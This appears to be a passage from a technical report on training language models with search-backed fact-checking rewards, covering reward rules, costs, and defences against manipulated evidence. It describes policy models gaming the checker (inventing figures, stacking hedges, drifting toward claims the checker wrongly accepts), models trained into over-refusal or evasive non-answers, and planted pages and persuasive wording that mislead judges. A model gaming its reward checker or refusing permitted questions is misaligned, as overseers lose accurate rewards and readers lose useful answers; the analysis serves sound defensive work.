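| Have no effect | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Get credit only if stated as uncertain | 71% | 83% | 86% |

Under the first two rules, the model does best by not mentioning the cause, even though that may be what the reader most wants to know. The third rule gives the model no reason to avoid the cause or to be careful about it. Only the fourth rule rewards the model most for discussing the cause and admitting that the evidence is unsettled.

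The fourth rule is also easy to exploit. A model could add any number of sentences beginning "some researchers think" and get credit for each one. To prevent this, the developer could give credit only when the checker finds credible sources that disagree, and only for claims that the reply's conclusion depends on. Other cautious claims would not affect the score.

It also helps to distinguish claims on which sources disagree from claims on which the search finds nothing. An invented survey usually belongs in the second group, because no one will have published a rebuttal of it. If unsettled claims don't affect the reward, the invented survey isn't penalized, and any persuasive value it has still raises the judge's score. A small penalty for a specific figure that the search can't find would remove the incentive to invent figures, as long as the penalty is larger than the amount one more claim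 adds to the judge's score.

Such a penalty would also apply to true claims about places with little online coverage. The developer could waive it when the reply cites a source that the checker can open and that contains the figure. This would encourage the model to cite its sources, which also helps the reader.

### Keeping the model willing to discuss contested subjects

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can work well for questions with short factual answers. Under the binary reward, that response scores 1, the same as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in one trivia test, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

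But that reward can teach a model to refuse too much. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns more on average than declining only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, which means p must be above 2/3. When they skipped the method's initial fine-tuning, or used the learning rate in its released code, the model ended up refusing almost everything. The released model declines most questions on one factual test, and its reported score rises partly because the measure leaves out refusals.

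Refusals are even less useful in long answers, where a model usually knows part of what the reader needs. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average score from 65.6 to 30.2. The average rose to 69.1 when the model instead labeled each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then wrote an answer using only the reliable steps. However, the training labels came from VeriScore, which treats unsettled claims as unsupported, so the model could learn to leave out disputed evidence that a reader should hear about.

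On a political question, a model can pass a binary check without refusing to answer, by saying almost nothing that could be contradicted. Asked whether a city should lower its speed limit, it could reply that people disagree and that the choice depends on local priorities. The reader would learn nothing about what happened when Wales lowered its limit.

*Baichuan-M3* tries to prevent this kind of caution by applying the factual penalty only to replies that already do the task well. The penalty is close to zero for task scores below 0.75 and close to full strength above 0.95. An evasive reply gains nothing from avoiding errors, because its task score is low.

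In between, the formula can give a reply a lower reward for a higher task score. Suppose 30% of a reply's claims, by weight, fail the check. A reply with a task score of 0.8 loses about 0.02 and ends up with 0.78, while one with a task score of 0.9 loses about 0.28 and ends up with 0.62. A model that can't reduce its errors would therefore earn more by staying at 0.8 than by improving to 0.9. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum score for answering the question and applying the same factual penalty to every reply.

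Whichever reward the developer chooses, average accuracy won't show whether the model has started to avoid difficult subjects. The developer can ask the same contested questions before and after training, then count the refusals, the supported claims, and the replies that mention the main evidence on each side. If replies about immigration lose half their supported claims while replies about sport lose none, the model has probably learned which subjects are hard for the checker.

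## What the checks cost and how to spend less

A policy model can write tens of thousands of replies during training, and a reward based on live fact checks requires checking each one. At current prices, the searches for a medium-sized training run cost between about $600 and $16,500. The model calls can cost less than the searches or more than $100,000, depending on which model reads the evidence. A developer can avoid much of this expense, but some of the usual ways to save money work badly for persuasive replies, where the whole argument may depend on one false claim.

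### The cost of one reply

For a reply with n claims, the cost of a check is roughly

cost = e + n(sq + v)

where e is the cost of extracting the claims, s is the number of searches per claim, q is the price of a search, and v is the cost of the model call that reads the results and gives a verdict. Extraction costs more for longer replies, so every part of the bill grows with the amount a reply says.

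Most of the token cost of a check comes from the text the checker reads. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word.) When Li and colleagues ran VeriScore on 50 replies, it used an average of 33 searches and 334,000 input tokens per reply, or about 10,000 tokens per claim. It wrote only about 3,400 tokens per reply. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives GPT-6.2 Sol's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so checking one of these replies would cost about $0.70, not including search fees. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much, or about $2.80 per reply.

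Human checking costs even more. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of $4 per response. The 2024 paper that introduced SAFE reported that the tool cost $0.19 per response, about a twentieth of the human price. Token prices have fallen since, but a checker that uses a strong model and reads a lot of text can easily cost more than SAFE did.

Using a single conversation to check all of a reply's claims can also cost more. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, search results count as input tokens again in later steps of the same conversation. Suppose a reply has 37 claims, and the search for each one adds 2,500 tokens, about the length of an average web page. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, so reading the results in 37 separate calls would cost about $0.19. In one long conversation, the model would process the first result 37 times, the second 36 times, and so on,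 which would cost $3.52. Prompt caching, which charges less for text the model has already processed, would reduce this to about $0.56.

Caching also saves money when a checker makes a separate call for each claim, because every call repeats the same instructions and examples. If this repeated text made up half of VeriScore's input, caching it would nearly halve the input cost with GPT-6.2 Sol. The verdicts wouldn't change, so it makes sense to do this before considering any saving that risks accuracy.

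### Faster checks, but just as many searches

The original VeriScore runs most of its steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut the average time per response from 2 minutes to less than 5 seconds by running steps in parallel. Their version sends every sentence to the claim extractor in one batch, runs the searches concurrently, and then checks all the claims in another batch. The total time depends mostly on the slowest call at each stage instead of the sum of all the calls.

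Running the checks in parallel doesn't reduce the number of searches. In Li and colleagues' tests, it cut VeriScore's time from 234.5 seconds to 10.9, but the checker still made about 33 searches and read about 334,000 tokens. Running so many model calls at once also takes a lot of hardware. Chen and colleagues used 32 H100 chips for the checker alone, and another 40 to train the policy model and generate its replies.

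The extra speed is still worth paying for, because the training chips would otherwise sit idle. Checking 32,000 replies one after another would take 87 days at 234.5 seconds each, but four days at 10.9 seconds. A developer can go faster by checking several replies at once, up to the search service's rate limit. Brave's *Getting started* page lists a standard capacity of 50 requests per second, so a million searches would take at least five and a half hours.

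Discounts for slower processing are hard to use during training. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and OpenAI gives 30% off when it can take up to two hours to respond. But the policy model can't finish a training step until the rewards arrive. At 64 prompts per step, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, 4,000 prompts take 63 steps, and waiting two hours at each would add more than five days. The discounts work much better for an audit, because nothing has to wait for the result.

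### The price of a training run

Suppose a developer trains on 4,000 prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, and generates eight replies to each, as Li and colleagues did. If each reply makes 37 claims and the checker searches once per claim, one pass through the prompts takes

4,000 × 8 × 37 = 1,184,000 searches.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per 1,000 searches for tools built into their models, plus the cost of reading the results. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches through Gemini, after 5,000 free ones a month. Services that only return results for the developer's own model to read are cheaper, with Brave charging $5 and Parallel (2026) charging $1. CostBench's *All Serper Plans & Pricing* lists prices from $0.30 to $1 for Serper, the service Chen and colleagues used.

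| Search service | Price per 1,000 searches | One reply | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Gemini | $14 | $0.52 | about $16,500 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | $10 | $0.37 | $11,840 |
| Brave | $5 | $0.19 | $5,920 |
| Parallel, or Serper's smallest plan | $1 | $0.04 | $1,184 |
| Serper, when buying 2.5 million searches | $0.50 | $0.02 | $592 |

The last row assumes that the developer uses all 2.5 million searches, which cost $1,250 and would cover two passes.

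One search per claim may be too few. Google says a single request to Gemini can lead to several searches. SAFE's default of five searches per claim would bring the run to 5.9 million searches, which would cost $59,200 at $10 per 1,000.

The model calls are often the larger expense. If a checker uses as many tokens per claim as VeriScore did in Li and colleagues' test, the run needs about 12 billion input tokens. That would cost about $25,500 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $102,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $128,000 for human checking at $4 per reply. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest text model on OpenAI's list, would cost about $640 at a discounted rate. But a cheaper model may flag more true claims, as GPT-5.4 mini did in the PolitiFact test, so a developer should measure its error rates before relying on it.

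### Checking fewer replies or fewer claims

The table compares ways to reduce the 1.184 million searches. Some of the figures depend on assumptions explained below.

| Saving | Searches left | Main risk with persuasive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Check only where the ranking could change | Depends on how close the scores are | Skipping a reply that leads because it invented evidence |
| Check 10 random claims per reply | 320,000 | Missing the one false claim that matters |
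| Reuse stored verdicts, if half the claims repeat | 592,000 | Applying an old verdict, or one for a slightly different claim |
| Try a knowledge base first | 272,000 or more | Poor coverage of recent events and causes |
| Use a small trained verifier | Depends on the design | Ignoring claims that aren't on its checklist |
| Avoid live search | 0 | Repeating the same mistakes and missing new facts |

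A developer who only needs to pick the better of two replies can sometimes skip a check without changing the result. In the reward R = J + λF, factual precision (F) can add at most λ to the judge's score (J). Suppose λ is 2, and the judge gives reply A a 7 and reply B a 6. B's total can't exceed 8, so if the checker supports more than half of A's claims, A's total will be higher and the developer can skip checking B. If the judge had given A a 9, the developer could skip both checks.

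Skipping the check when one reply is far ahead doesn't work if the penalty for false claims has no upper limit. If each false claim subtracts a point, a reply that leads by three points can still lose because of four false claims. Its lead may even come from those claims, so a high persuasiveness score is a poor reason to skip the check.

Skipping checks also distorts training, even when it doesn't change the ranking, because the policy model learns from how far apart rewards are as well as their order. A developer can therefore skip checks more safely when picking a winner than when calculating a training reward.

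Checking a random sample of each reply's claims also saves money. Checking 10 of 37 removes 73% of the searches, but if the reply has only one false claim, the sample will miss it 73% of the time. If seven are false, the sample will include at least one of them 91% of the time. The estimate of the reply's precision will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is too much for comparing two similar replies. Averaged over 1,000 replies, the sampling error falls to about a third of a point, so this method works well for tracking a model's overall accuracy.

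Sampling is less risky in training than in a single comparison. If the developer multiplies the penalty for each false claim found in the sample by 3.7, the average penalty is the same as with a full check, although individual rewards are noisier. The sample has to be random, because a policy model could learn to put false claims in the places a fixed rule would leave unchecked.

For persuasive replies, it is better to check every claim that the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest. In the reply about speed limits, the checker should always look up the fall in speeds and the claim about what caused the fall in collisions, but it could check the date of the change only if that claim is in the sample.

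### Reusing earlier verdicts

Replies to the same prompt often repeat the same facts, so a developer can store each verdict and reuse it. When Li and colleagues built the checklists for KLCF, their search-free reward, they reduced the average from 38 supported claims per question to 11 by removing duplicates and unimportant claims. This suggests that storing verdicts could save many searches, though it doesn't show exactly how much the answers overlapped. Stored verdicts would save more searches on a second pass through the same prompts.

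The main danger in reusing stored verdicts is matching claims that look alike but mean different things. "Average speeds fell by 3.8mph" and "average speeds fell by 8mph" differ only in the number, and software that matches claims by general similarity could give the false claim the verdict stored for the true one. A stored verdict should apply only when the numbers, dates, places and hedges all match. It should also expire, and sooner for claims about current statistics than for claims about historical facts.

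Storing verdicts also makes errors more persistent, because one mistaken verdict affects every reply that uses the claim. The developer can recheck a small random share of stored verdicts, and a larger share of those that affect many rewards.

Keeping the evidence as well would let a better model reconsider the verdicts later, but not every search plan allows this. According to the AWS listing for Brave's search service, customers need a plan with storage rights to keep results.

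### Replacing the web search

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a free source first. It looks up each claim in DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and searches the web only if the database doesn't settle the claim. With one set of models, the system needed the web for about 23% of claims.

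That would leave 272,000 searches in the example run if each of those claims needed one. But Kolli and colleagues' system writes three to five queries each time it searches the web, so the total would be between 817,000 and 1.36 million. The system saves many searches compared with running several queries for every claim, but few or none compared with running one query per claim.

Accuracy stayed high on simple claims. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, the best version had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the best version that used only the web. The score fell to 0.78 on a harder set designed to mislead checkers. These tests left out claims without enough evidence to decide. When Kolli and colleagues included them, accuracy on FEVER fell from 93% to 70%.

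DBpedia stores facts such as a person's birthplace, but political arguments don't usually depend on such facts. It is unlikely to record whether a speed limit caused a fall in collisions, so claims like that would need a web search far more than 23% of the time. A wrong match in the database is worse than no match, because the system accepts the verdict and never searches the web. For persuasive replies, curated evidence on the topic would be a better first source, with a web search for any claim it doesn't clearly settle.

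Anyone copying the original system will also need a different search service. The original used Google's Programmable Search API, and Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* gives existing users until 1 January 2027 to move to an alternative.

A small trained model can reduce the cost of reading evidence. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check whether an answer includes the facts on a prepared list (*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*). Its average F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a similar model without the training and 0.74 for one with 235 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels treated as correct, so these scores measure agreement with another model, not with people.

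This verifier rewards a reply for including known facts from a prepared list but doesn't check for false claims, so a reply that covers the whole list and adds an invented survey can still get full marks. Each question's list also takes one to two hours to prepare, so 4,000 prompts would take 40 to 80 hours even if the developer prepared 100 lists at a time. Ma and colleagues hadn't yet used the verifier in a training run. A small model trained to read search results and label each claim would suit persuasive replies better, although it would still need the searches.

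Avoiding live search altogether, as KLCF does, saves the most time and tokens. KLCF's reward takes 2 seconds per reply when run in parallel and processes about 1,450 tokens, compared with VeriScore's 334,000. A full training step takes 212 seconds with KLCF and 1,141 seconds with a FActScore reward.

The preparation takes about 20 hours, so KLCF saves time overall only after 78 steps, more than the 63 in the example run. It saves chip-hours sooner, after about 20 steps, because the preparation uses four chips and training uses 16. The developer can also reuse the preparation in later runs. But KLCF can't look up recent figures, so it isn't safe as the only check on political arguments.

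### Spending more on the claims that matter

Some of the money saved on minor claims can pay for more searches on important ones. Suppose a reply makes 37 claims and a model identifies five as essential to the reply's conclusion. The checker runs three searches for each of those five, including one for evidence against the claim. It then runs one search for each of eight claims chosen at random from the other 32. That makes 23 searches per reply and 736,000 for the run, 38% fewer than searching once for every claim. At Brave's price, the searches would cost $3,680 instead of $5,920.

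If the model fails to recognise an essential claim, the checker still has a one-in-four chance of picking it at random. Before training, the developer can run full checks on a few hundred replies and count how often the cheaper method misses a false claim that changes the conclusion. If it misses too many, the developer can treat more claims as essential.

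## How a search-backed judge can be misled and how to protect it

A checker can give a wrong verdict by accident when it misreads a page or finds too little coverage. It can also be wrong because its search found false pages that somebody published, or because the policy model learned in training which false claims the checker accepts. State propaganda and machine-written pages already appear in AI search answers, although in most tests chatbots rejected more false stories than they repeated. A developer can limit the damage by saving the evidence, tracing claims to their origins and keeping a second checker out of training, but each measure reduces coverage, makes the evidence less current or takes staff time.

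### Where the process is exposed

A search-backed judge turns the reply's text into a search query, gets a ranked list of results, reads the pages, reaches a verdict and assigns a score. Different people can influence different steps.

| Point | Who can influence it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reply's wording | The policy model, or an operator who instructs it | The judge scores a flawed argument too highly |
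| The search ranking | The search company, and site owners who want to rank well | Poor sources appear above better ones |
| The retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish online | The checker accepts false evidence |
| The published explanation of a verdict | Anyone who reads it | An outsider learns what the verdict depended on |

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording raised judge models' scores for wrong maths answers by up to 8%. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that planted evidence can reverse an automated fact-checker's verdict, and that its published explanations make this easier.

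Outside actors and policy models cause different problems. A government or company plants pages to make people believe particular claims, and it may not know that the judge exists. A policy model can drift during training towards false claims that the checker wrongly accepts, without anyone intending it. Better sources help against planted pages, but the model can still drift towards false claims that the checker accepts because it misreads good sources.

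Drift can also spread planted material. If a planted page supports a false claim about the war in Ukraine, the judge still rewards replies that include the claim, and the policy model may learn to repeat it to people who would never have seen the page.

### What has already reached AI search answers

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined Latvia's October 2026 election using 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The answers were still generally factual.

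Little of this material came from sites suspected of targeting AI. The Pravda network consists of about 150 seemingly independent sites that republish Russian state content, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It supplied only 44 of the 4,531 citations to hostile sources, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often. The share of answers with hostile sources also did not rise before the election, so the assistants' ordinary way of choosing sources probably explains most of these citations.

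Estimates of how often chatbots repeat false stories vary widely, mainly because researchers choose different stories and count differently.

- *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that 5% of 416 answers collected in April 2025 supported Kremlin-linked disinformation.
- Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the aims of a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Another 52% rejected or refuted its claims, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says is no longer in use.
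- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time, and failed less often than the first page of search results did.
- Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. That includes answers with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

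The 70% figure comes from questions about data voids, topics that propaganda sites cover and mainstream outlets don't. Hostile sources can appear on well-documented topics too, as they did in Latvia, but they seem to produce false answers mainly when a search finds little else. An obscure or invented claim in a persuasive reply is likely to fall into a data void.

When few sources cover a topic, very little false material may be enough to mislead a judge. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, describes putting a false page on his own website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Claude did not, according to the extract in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in simple ways to spread misinformation* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*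 recounts a Chinese state television investigation in which chatbots recommended a fitness tracker that didn't exist.

Machine-written pages can mislead a checker even when nobody is targeting it. Grokipedia is an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times across more than a dozen questions in the Guardian's tests. EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move* describes factual errors, unreliable sources and political bias in Grokipedia's articles.

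### Saving dated copies of the evidence

A judge that searches the live web can give the same claim different verdicts on different days, and the developer may never learn why. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those queries. Such changes may improve the answers, but if one happened halfway through a training run, identical replies would get different rewards before and after it.

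To avoid this, a developer can save the pages that a search returns, record the date, and use the saved copies for every check in that training run. This keeps out false pages published later. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can delete it and recalculate every verdict that relied on it.

A snapshot can still contain planted material. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from the Pravda network are in Common Crawl, a popular web archive. Excluding pages less than a month old would have kept out Germain's page when the chatbots first repeated it, but it wouldn't remove older propaganda.

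The main drawback is that a snapshot, like KLCF's prepared checklists, leaves out figures published after its date. For recent events, the developer could allow live searches of a few official and news sites and save those pages too.

### Choosing and labelling sources

Blocking known propaganda sites may not change the answers. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it, but the answers agreed with the contested claim about equally often (10 and 13 of 34). The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and other sites may have repeated the same claims.

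NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) is far more optimistic and describes guardrails that "completely" detoxify affected models. NewsGuard sells this kind of data, so a developer should test the filters before relying on that claim.

Any list also reflects its makers' judgement. In the Latvian study, counting only sources that hostile states own cuts the Russian-language figure from 34.6% to 17.8%. The most frequently cited hostile source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. An exclusion list based on state ownership would probably not exclude bb.lv, while one based on editorial line would, but might also exclude outlets its makers merely dislike. According to Wikipedia's *Global Disinformation Index*, the index has been accused of political bias and gets some of its funding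 from companies that license its exclusion list.

A list of approved sources keeps out more bad pages than a block list. Stanford reports that curated evidence helps AI fact-checkers, but the judge will rate claims that the approved sources don't cover as "not settled". An approved list could also strengthen the left-leaning skew that researchers found among credible US sources. Before adopting either kind of list, a developer can run the mirrored political claims with and without it and check whether one side's verdicts change more than the other's.

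Many sources should be labelled rather than banned. Russia's defence ministry is a good source for its own announcements but a poor one for who controls a Ukrainian village. The checker's software should attach the label automatically, because AI assistants rarely do so themselves. Defence24 reports that only 42 of 773 answers citing selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text.

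### Counting origins instead of pages

A checker that counts pages can treat copies of one source as independent confirmation. Miller reports that the models cited the sanctioned operation's content through 437 different links, which made one source look like many. The same problem can arise without intent to deceive. Grokipedia's articles often come almost entirely from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two may add no evidence beyond what Wikipedia provides.

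The checker should therefore trace each page's information to its source, and count two pages as independent only if their authors got the information separately. Models can sometimes do this. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Claude pointed out that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry. A checker that requires two independent sources would mark this claim "not settled".

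But models don't do it reliably. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, ranging from "no evidence" to a plain statement that Russia had taken the village. A developer could have the checker list each page's origin in a fixed format, then use ordinary software for the counting.

A strict rule would also reject many good claims. In the speed-limit reply, the collision figures come from one official dataset and the speed figure from one public body. The developer could accept a single origin for routine official statistics with published methods, and require a second for disputed events, causes and surprising figures. Many true claims would still be left unsettled in places with few news outlets.

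### Treating pages only as evidence

The checker should never follow instructions it finds on a retrieved page. It can reduce the risk of doing so by extracting only the relevant sentence, the publisher and the date, and passing those to a separate model for the verdict. Separating the steps does not protect against a page that states a false fact. He et al. regard false evidence as a greater danger than instructions hidden in pages, partly because searches rarely return such instructions.

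A page's claims about its sources also need checking. NPR reports that Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A page saying that *Le Point* reported something doesn't prove that it did, so the checker has to find the original article.

Software can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the saved page. This check would catch invented quotes, but a model or a person still has to decide whether a real quote supports the claim. NPR cites research in which the listed sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. The developer should keep the full page for anyone reviewing the verdict.

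### Keeping the reply's rhetoric away from the checker

Warning a judge about persuasive language isn't enough to protect it. In maths tests by Hwang and colleagues, some warnings reduced the effect of such language, but none removed it. The tests added set phrases to wrong answers and used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much persuasive language would sway a newer judge, or whether a policy model would learn to use such phrases in training.

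A safer design gives the checker only the rewritten claims. In the speed-limit example, it would see the claim that speeds fell by 8mph, but not the question about how many more families must get "that phone call". Splitting the reply into narrow claims can also help, since He and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of earlier, cruder kinds of planted evidence, though not of the kind they developed.

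The search query also needs neutral wording. In the Latvian study, 80% of answers about whether the country discriminates against Russian speakers cited at least one hostile source, compared with 56.7% of answers to a neutral question about minority-language rights. The two questions differ in substance as well as tone, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing results from two wordings. The search language matters too, so a checker that searches in local languages should record which one produced the evidence.

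A checker that sees only the rewritten claims lacks any context they leave out. This separation also doesn't protect the judge, which still reads the whole reply.

### Deciding what to publish

Published explanations help honest readers find mistakes, but they also show outsiders which evidence mattered. During training, a developer can keep them private, since nobody outside the company needs them to use the model. It can release a sample afterwards, with the sources and dates, so outsiders can examine how the checker works. A public fact-checking service has a harder choice, because readers would have little basis for trusting it if it hid its reasons.

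### Testing with a checker that training never used

To detect drift, a developer needs a second checker whose verdicts never affect the reward. It should use a different model and search service, since another version of the same checker would probably make many of the same mistakes. EU DisinfoLab describes a German test in which ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more on government and civil society sources. A second search system may therefore find evidence that the first one misses.

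Suppose the developer runs both checkers on ten claims from each of 300 replies at several points in training. Factual precision rises from 75% to 90% according to the training checker, but only from 74% to 79% according to the second checker. With 3,000 claims, sampling error is about one point, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The policy model may have learned to use claims or wording that suit the training checker.

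A second checker that makes more mistakes would also show a smaller gain, even if the improvement were real. The developer should compare the checkers' error rates on claims with known answers, before and after training, then read the claims they disagree on.

This test is cheap, since six rounds would take 18,000 searches, or $90 at Brave's price, plus the model calls. But the second checker loses its independence if the developer keeps choosing whichever training settings score best on it. The developer would be safer saving it for a few planned tests and replacing it from time to time. Even then, both checkers can accept the same planted page.

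### Having people review reversed verdicts

Human reviewers are most useful where verdicts change. The developer can recheck stored claims after updating the snapshot, changing a source list or switching models, and flag for review any that switch between "supported" and "contradicted". A reversal may reflect a corrected official figure, but it may also come from a newly planted page or a fault in the checker.

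Some reversals will be random, as Mistral's answers about Volnoye suggest. Running each check three times before involving a person would remove many of them. If 2% of 10,000 stored verdicts were still reversed, reviewers would have 200 to read, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. They should start with reversals that depend on new or unfamiliar sites.

Reviewers should see the old and new evidence without knowing which verdict came first or which political side each verdict helps. They also need a random sample of verdicts that never changed, because a false page in the first snapshot may have misled the checker from the start.
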